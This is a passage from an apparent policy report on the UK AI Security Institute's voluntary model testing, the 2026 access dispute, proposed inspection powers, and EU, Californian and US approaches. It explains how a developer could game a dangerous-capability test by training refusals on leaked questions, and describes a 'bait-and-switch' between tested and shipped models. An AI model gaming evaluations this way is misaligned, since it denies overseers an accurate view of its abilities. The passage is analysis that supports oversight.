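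The strongest arguments on each side do not refute each other. The danger from anthrax recipes is a reason to hire biologists and red-teamers, but it is not a reason against spending more on tackling discrimination. The need for specialists also does not explain why they had to work outside a regulator. The European Commission opened ECAT, whose specialists assist its enforcement staff, in April 2023, the same month Britain funded its Taskforce. DSIT's founding paper for AISI does not mention ECAT.

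### No law to build on

The government's statements best support an explanation based on legal powers. The white paper set out five principles for AI, including safety, fairness and accountability, which existing regulators would apply but which would have no new legal force. The government expected to later require regulators to take account of the principles, but would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked. It ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers argued that rushing to legislate would burden businesses, and that specific action on large language models would be "premature".

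When Sunak turned to frontier models in June 2023, no British law gave officials a general right to test one before release. Regulators confirmed this in February 2026, when they told the human rights committee that their powers over AI applied only to its use and deployment. Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission could not approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

Even a short bill on model testing could hardly have passed in the 19 weeks between Hogarth's appointment and the summit. The government had proposed a regulator for online harms in April 2019, and the resulting act became law four and a half years later, in October 2023. The companies had also already offered access.

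Speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the government could have asked for powers after the summit. In February 2024 it accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but it proposed none. Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised to regulate the handful of companies building those systems. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still described an institute that depended on the companies' goodwill and said its early access to models had come under threat.

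Voluntary access also had advantages that may have made ministers reluctant to change it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that AISI began large-scale tests as soon as it had access. His praise carries less weight than a regulator's would, because companies have reason to favour a testing body that cannot punish them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that some analysts have worried that this closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

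DSIT also hoped that AISI could act as a trusted intermediary between AI companies, because competition law and concern for intellectual property limit what they can tell one another. A company would probably tell less to a body that could fine it. DSIT did not give this as a reason for denying AISI powers, so the connection is an inference. Some people who want stricter rules also support separating testing from enforcement. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a statutory AI regulator and recommended that it be distinct from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's report *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

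### A short record on both sides

In the autumn of 2023, AISI's founders could reasonably have thought inspection too unproven to use, though no official appears to have said so publicly. They could read the DRCF's papers and the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of methods, but could find few completed cases. New York had been enforcing its law on hiring software for only four months. The ICO had just begun auditing recruitment tools, and its results were a year away, as were the first audits under the Digital Services Act. Ofcom had received its new powers only about a week before AISI opened.

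Model testing did not have a longer record than inspection. DSIT conceded that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, that most of the work took place inside the AI companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. The Taskforce could point to ARC Evals, which had already tested systems for OpenAI and Anthropic, but an official comparing the completed work in the two fields would have had little reason to prefer either.

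If the government had been waiting for evidence that inspection worked, it should also have taken more interest once results arrived. By the end of 2024 it had the ICO's report on recruitment tools and the first European audits to study, but in February 2025 it announced that AISI would not work on bias.

Ritchie and colleagues write that the Taskforce built on the success and working methods of the government's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. Hogarth called his team "a start-up inside government", and its director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. In such a crisis unit, ministers bring in outside specialists, give them money quickly and let them report directly to the top of government. Officials who had recently seen this approach work for vaccines might have chosen it again without comparing it with a regulator's.

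### The summit and the open letter

Campaigners saw this as a political choice. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers.

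The letter, which the TUC published in full, called the summit a closed event preoccupied with "the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems" built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories pointed instead to people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by one for a loan, and to biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British government bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias on a massive scale.

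The letter is good evidence that many groups felt shut out, but weaker evidence about inspection. The signatories demanded "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" but did not mention audits, inspection or regulators' powers. Sunak had already announced AISI when they published it.

Some advocates of auditing were invited to the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 organisations from academia and civil society and 40 from industry and related bodies. The list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. AI Now and Mozilla were both on the guest list and among the letter's signatories. But the summit invited almost no organisations that represent the likely victims of algorithmic harm. No trade union was on the list, and neither were Amnesty or Liberty. In RUSI's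 *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, Stephanie Hare listed unions, civil liberties groups and children's rights organisations among those whose expertise was missing.

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, said the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting limited it to about 100 people. Other organisations set up the AI Fringe (2023), a parallel series of events, to bring in more voices and subjects beyond frontier safety. The small venue explains why the list was short, but not why several AI companies ranked above the first trade union. In any case, the summit was the wrong place to influence AISI's design, because the Taskforce had chosen its advisers and partners over the previous months. None of them came from a regulator.

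The other political reason was that testing let ministers act on AI without committing to a law. Sunak came close to saying this in his speech of 26 October. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, then in opposition, called him an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave national security risks and then declined to act on them.

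Sunak's reason is a fair one for not limiting what a model may do, but a poor one for not giving officials a right to examine it, since such a law is meant to produce the missing understanding. The Online Safety Act, which gives Ofcom such a right over online platforms, became law on the day he gave the speech.

A wish to avoid regulation does not explain why AISI tested for weapons and not for bias. The government could have founded a voluntary institute to audit hiring software without making any more legal commitments.

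### France and the European Union

Comparison with other governments helps to separate these explanations only where those governments made their own choices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Because these institutes copied a design, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence that the design was necessary. The EU and France are better tests, because the EU started from a different position and France assembled its institute from different parts.

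The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and the early drafts focused on uses of AI, as British policy did. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose systems. Negotiators later added stricter duties for models that might pose systemic risks, which they first defined as models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Few models met that threshold at the time. The act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission, which also enforces the Digital Services Act, supervises these models through its AI Office. Araujo and colleagues contrast the British and American institutes, which focused on research, with the EU's body, whose standards feed directly into regulation.

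France announced its institute, INESIA, at the end of January 2025. It is a partnership of existing public bodies, not a new agency. The state's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's department for business steer it. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and PEReN. PEReN, founded in 2020, is a team of data scientists and engineers who help French regulators and ministries examine online platforms and their algorithms; no equivalent British team joined AISI.

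| If this were enough to explain AISI | One would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A model has no single use | No government would place legal duties on model developers | The EU did so while Britain was setting up AISI |
| The founders feared misuse and loss of control | An institute led by security officials would leave out the regulators' experts | INESIA includes PEReN |
| Britain had no law to use | Where a law was already under way, oversight of models would have legal force | The EU added models to a bill that it was already negotiating |
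| Inspection had too short a record | Governments would draw on it once there were results | France brought in PEReN, and two weeks later Britain dropped bias from AISI's work |
| Ministers wanted to avoid regulation | Governments willing to regulate would connect testing to enforcement | The EU did |

France put security officials and the regulators' technical staff in one institute, so a focus on security did not force Britain to keep them apart. But PEReN's membership does not show that its methods have influenced how INESIA tests models. France was joining up existing bodies and may have included PEReN because it was available. France also had less need than Britain to decide whether its institute should have powers, because EU law already covered the developers and France could leave enforcement to the Commission.

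### Which explanations hold

The best explanation for AISI's dependence on promises is that Britain had no law to rely on and ministers did not want to pass one. It is also the only explanation that rests largely on what ministers said. In March the white paper gave the reasons for not legislating, and Sunak repeated them in October. EU legislators faced the same models in the same months and chose to legislate, which shows that Britain's decision was a policy choice. However, the EU could amend a bill already in negotiation, while Britain would have had to start one.

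AISI measures abilities instead of checking compliance because of the nature of the models. Even a regulator with full powers would have needed tests like AISI's to learn whether a model could help with an anthrax attack. This is the strongest part of the safety side's case, and it holds whether or not the founders came from the laboratories.

The founders' backgrounds and fears probably explain which abilities AISI measured first and why work on societal impacts stayed small, but this is an inference from hiring, timing and the subjects AISI dropped. DSIT's argument about national security would have led to much the same priorities. Distinguishing the two explanations would require records of how officials decided what to leave out, or testimony from people such as Rumman Chowdhury, who worked on societal impacts and left.

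Two other explanations are weaker. The short record of inspection may have discouraged anyone from proposing it, but it cannot explain a preference for model testing, which was just as new. Unions and rights groups were excluded from the Bletchley Park summit, which probably weakened the pressure to deal with present harms. But their exclusion came too late to shape the institute, which Sunak had announced the week before, and the groups that knew most about auditing algorithms did attend.

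## Attempts to give model testing legal force, 2024 to 2026

By the spring of 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, it was no longer clear that AI companies would keep their promise to let AISI test new models before release. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four main developers had not given AISI the access it had asked for. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to name publicly any developer that withheld a model. This would use bad publicity to put pressure on developers, as outside auditors of face-recognition software had done.

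### What a test leaves out

Between January and April 2024, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing firms, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed the published research on model evaluations. In *Under the radar?* (2024), published that July, they concluded that evaluations are useful for exploring what a model can do but insufficient for deciding whether it is safe. The interview sample was too small to show how common the field's problems were.

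A developer can game a test it has seen in advance. Suppose a test has 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, and a model would answer 60 of them correctly. If the developer gets hold of 30 questions and trains the model to refuse them, the score drops to about 42, which is 60% of the remaining 70. The model still gives as much help as before with anything outside those 30 questions. On a test of useful skills, a developer would instead train the model on the answers. The Institute suggested that regulators keep some tests confidential, as AISI already did with the details of its methods.

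Testers may also examine a different model from the one that people use. Small changes to a product built on a model, or a customer's own additional training, can override the model's safety features. The Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the developer ships another. AISI's testers could usually only send the model questions through an interface. Without seeing the training data, they could hardly tell whether the developer could have removed a dangerous ability earlier.

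The Institute's most basic objection was that safety depends on how people use a product. A regulator can judge a cancer drug because it knows who will take the drug and why. A test of GPT-4 shows little about the safety of a debt-advice app built on it, where worried users may trust the answers too much. According to the Institute's interviewees, companies also tended to choose tests that served their own interests, and people affected by AI had little part in designing tests.

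The Institute wanted AISI to study "the people, processes and governance decisions" behind advanced AI systems. Its 2020 workshop on social media had asked for similar evidence on policies and processes. The Institute also wanted laws that would let AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block unsafe releases. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry fees might have to cover part of this.

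These demands were in tension with the Institute's own findings. In May it argued that testing means little unless a regulator can refuse approval before a product goes on sale. In July it ranked three uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time, with gathering evidence for policy first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing models before release last. The Institute therefore wanted regulators to use evaluations for the purpose it considered least workable.

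One argument for letting regulators refuse approval before the tests are reliable is that this power lets regulators in other fields set and enforce standards. On this view, the power has to come first and the tests will improve because of it. Drug regulation supports the argument, but until the tests improve, a regulator that refused to approve a model would have to defend its decision with evidence that a company could fairly attack.

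Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, continued the Institute's case, arguing that AI should be "safe before sale". In July 2026 the Institute published another report on AISI, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The report praised AISI's technical ability but found that its testing was disconnected from regulatory action, so officials could identify a risk but not prevent it. In 2024 the Institute had wanted AISI itself to have the power to block a release, but it now called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appeared.

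### The access dispute of 2026

Voluntary access seems to have improved after 2024. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that AISI could test almost every Western frontier model before release, and that only the United States had comparable access (CNA, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*). He said he would consider regulation if the arrangement stopped working, but did not want to obsess over "the mechanism".

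By then the American government had shown that it could cut off access, whatever the companies wanted. In June the US Department of Commerce ruled that Anthropic needed licences to offer its two most powerful models to foreigners. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to a press release from the University of Surrey. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026), researchers from Oxford then told MPs that Britain could not rely on keeping access to the most advanced systems.

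On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. There is little public evidence of how much access AISI lost. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. This confirms the loss of one model, but ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

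Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, nearly three times as long as AISI took to publish its findings on the first Mythos model after Anthropic announced it in April.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government attributed this to work with developers and the US government. Narayan added that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

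A British law might not have helped much in September, though advocates of legislation can cite the episode as proof that goodwill is not enough. If Parliament had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while Washington was asking it not to, the company would have had to refuse one of the two governments, and most of its staff and computers are in the United States. Britain's only real threat would have been to bar the company from its market of nearly 70 million people. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed in 2024 to make access a condition of operating in Britain. It also wanted Britain to agree its rules with the United States and the EU, and the dispute suggests that this agreement matters at least as much as the statute.

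A law would help more in a situation like that of 2024, when companies withheld models for their own reasons and no foreign government stood in the way.

### An inspection clause in a cyber bill

On the day Narayan announced that AISI had regained its access, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that, since at least early September, ministers had been considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

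A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as far broader, saying the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refused.

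If Smith is right, the clause would give British officials most of the powers that regulatory inspection requires, though indirectly. A developer would fall under the bill as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company used its model. The bill might not cover a dangerous model that no essential service used, and it would not cover most software that scores CVs. It would deal mainly with cyber security and would not address discrimination.

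Smith objected that the government had introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, given that Ofcom's inspection powers went through years of drafts and committee hearings, during which the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out gaps.

She also warned that regulation delays products, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection law or the companies' own priorities. The difference of four percentage points is a better guide to how EU-style rules might affect releases, but still a rough one, because the EU differs from Britain in many other ways.

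At the start of December the bill had still not become law. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said only that the government would pass it.

### The committee's regulator and the Prime Minister's guardrails

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest British proposal in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee has eleven MPs from three parties, with a Labour majority. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independent checks on safety claims, protection for whistleblowers and any definition of unacceptable risk. The committee praised AISI but said that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models or action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety.

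Its evidence included testimony from former employees of AI companies, who described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law, each company set its own threshold for what was unsafe and judged for itself whether its models had crossed it.

Under the committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent verification of a company's claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment. The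 reassessment rule would deal with the bait-and-switch that the Ada Lovelace Institute had described, if someone other than the developer decided which changes were material.

The committee acknowledged that British law had limited reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and once a company has published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them. A regulator could stop a British firm from selling a service based on such a model, but could not recall the copies. The committee therefore also wanted an international convention, but thought Britain should legislate without waiting for one.

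Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also asked for legislation in September, with a single AI regulator and rules graded by risk. Its concerns were closer to those of the inspection proposals. They included discrimination, the use of personal data, and people's inability to challenge a decision when they do not know that software made it, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

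Burnham addressed the subject twelve days after the Commons report, at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the other committees question the Prime Minister. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wanted governments to agree on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
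- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hoped to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, with a summit in November 2027. AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government's account of his statement does not mention a new regulator or a power to compel access. Three of the guardrails overlap with gaps that the committee had identified. The committee wanted Parliament to fill those gaps by statute, while Burnham proposed to negotiate the guardrails with other countries,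 including the United States, whose president had just chosen voluntary rules.

The November budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not specify how much AISI will receive.

### What other governments chose

The EU has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act already required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers whose models pose systemic risks also had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

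Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission first asks a developer for documents and information. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

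A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365), so a developer that expected a test to delay a profitable release by a month might decide to pay it. The power to withdraw the model is a stronger threat, but the Commission would need time to use it. Its case against X under the Digital Services Act took two years to produce a fine, and a frontier model may have a successor within months. Developers also do not have to wait for the Commission's approval before release, a requirement the Ada Lovelace Institute had considered essential.

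The standard is also less definite than the sanctions. The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but sets no limit on how dangerous a model's abilities may be, so much depends on the company's own judgement, as with the risk assessments that Facebook and X write. Companies may sign the Commission's code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories are expected to bring in independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

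California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets rules for their independence and transparency. SB 53, a 2025 law, already required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

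On 18 November, the day of the Commons report, Newsom published recommendations for going further, according to the Los Angeles newspaper Random Lengths News. The state would set minimum standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. One of the experts behind the recommendations, the Stanford professor Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the American AI Safety Institute. The recommendations are not yet binding, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

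The federal government preferred to rely on promises from the companies. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (September 2026) called it an agreement to "self-police". The table compares it with the arrangements already in place elsewhere.

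| | AISI | EU AI Act | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | AISI's staff and contractors | The developer; the Commission or its experts if needed | Independent verifiers and registered auditors | The company and an external auditor |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer for its tests, the Commission for its own | Probably the company under review | The company |
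| Compelled access | No | Yes | Apparently not; the November proposals would require testing | No |
| Standard | None that a model can fail | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk | Safety and risk, or the state law in question | The companies' commitments |
| Sanction | None | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | Penalties under the law that the auditor checks | None in law |

The accord's external auditor has the same weakness as the Digital Services Act's auditors, because the company she audits chooses and pays her. She also has no statute to audit against. She could still be useful if she published a list of the promises the company had broken. The accord would then work through publicity, as the MPs wanted in 2024.

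California at least tries to regulate auditors, an idea that Britain's DRCF suggested in 2022 but then only researched. But a register of auditors is useful mainly if companies have to hire from it, and so far that has only been recommended. AISI avoids the conflict of interest altogether because it is publicly funded, though few governments have matched its spending. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, according to Mint, compared with roughly £66 million for AISI.

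### What a right of access would include

A statute that gives officials "access" to a model has to define the word. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, have proposed a vocabulary. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels:

- With black-box access, an evaluator can ask the model questions and read its answers.
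- With grey-box access, she also sees some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- With white-box access, she can examine the weights, the training data and the records of how the company built the model.

An investigator with black-box access can learn a good deal about whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen. Finding out whether the developer knew of the danger and ignored it requires the development records, which count as white-box access here and would have been among the first things an algorithm inspector requested. A law that promises access without specifying the level could leave a regulator with little more access than an ordinary customer has.

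Security risks give developers a serious reason to resist deeper access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identified seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test has ended. A regulator holding the weights of several companies' models would be a target for hostile intelligence services. The researchers recommend measures such as limiting access to what a particular test requires and ending it on a fixed date. Inspectors could also work on the developer's premises, as data protection auditors sometimes do. The researchers' framework covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so a British or European law would have to adapt it.

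### Whether testers should also enforce

Three practical arguments support the committee's wish to keep AISI separate from the new regulator. A company may show more of its unfinished work to people who cannot fine it. Researchers who join the government to study frontier models may not want to spend their time preparing court cases. And a tester who relies on consent can start as soon as the company agrees, while a regulator has to give reasons and allow for appeals. DSIT had given AISI the mission of minimising surprise, which depends more on early and frank information than on a power to punish.

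Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* answers people who think AISI makes regulation unnecessary by pointing out that AISI can only advise. The record of 2024 and 2026 supports him on access. There is less public evidence that developers have ignored AISI's findings, partly because AISI publishes only some of them.

The companies' own calls for laws also weaken the argument from cooperation. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules with independent assessments, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, which noted that a rich company can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Companies that ask for compulsory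 tests are unlikely to stop speaking to AISI just because a regulator exists, though they may become more careful about what they say.

Separating AISI from the regulator also makes it hard to decide how much information they should share. Developers will treat AISI as part of the regulator if it passes on everything it learns, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator will need its own testers, and there are few to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already worry about overstretching AISI's technical staff.

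A right of access need not come with a power to punish, though much of this argument treats them as one thing. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash, but it investigates to prevent further accidents, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. Parliament could likewise give AISI a legal right to test models and leave fines and bans to another body. The committee's division of labour is compatible with this. Such an arrangement would remove the weakness that became clear in 2024 and keep most of what the defenders of separation value, though companies would probably still prefer testing they can refuse.

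### What returned from the inspection proposals

Several parts of the earlier proposals are now in law or in serious drafts. The EU can compel access, a power the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted Ofcom to have, and can bring in outside experts. California registers auditors and sets rules for their independence, which is part of what Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini asked for in 2022. The Commons committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of incidents and near misses. These would produce some of the evidence that participants in the 2020 workshop hoped to get by interviewing engineers.

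The proposals have mostly dropped the study of systems in use. Under the committee's plan, a frontier regulator would examine a model and the company that built it, and could order a new assessment when the model changed. The equality commission and the ICO would still handle the case of an employer whose software ranks women below men, with their existing budgets. The Joint Committee on Human Rights tried to address both problems in one bill. California's AB 1405 might do so on a smaller scale, because its auditors check compliance with state law, which covers more than catastrophic risk.

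The committee's summary, the account of California's recommendations and Burnham's statement do not mention the DRCF's earlier papers or the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on inspecting algorithms. Even the Institute's *Safety first?* takes its main comparison from the approval of new medicines and does not refer to the Institute's reports of 2020 and 2021. Legislators may have arrived at similar powers independently, since anyone who has to check a company that can refuse access will eventually want a right to it.
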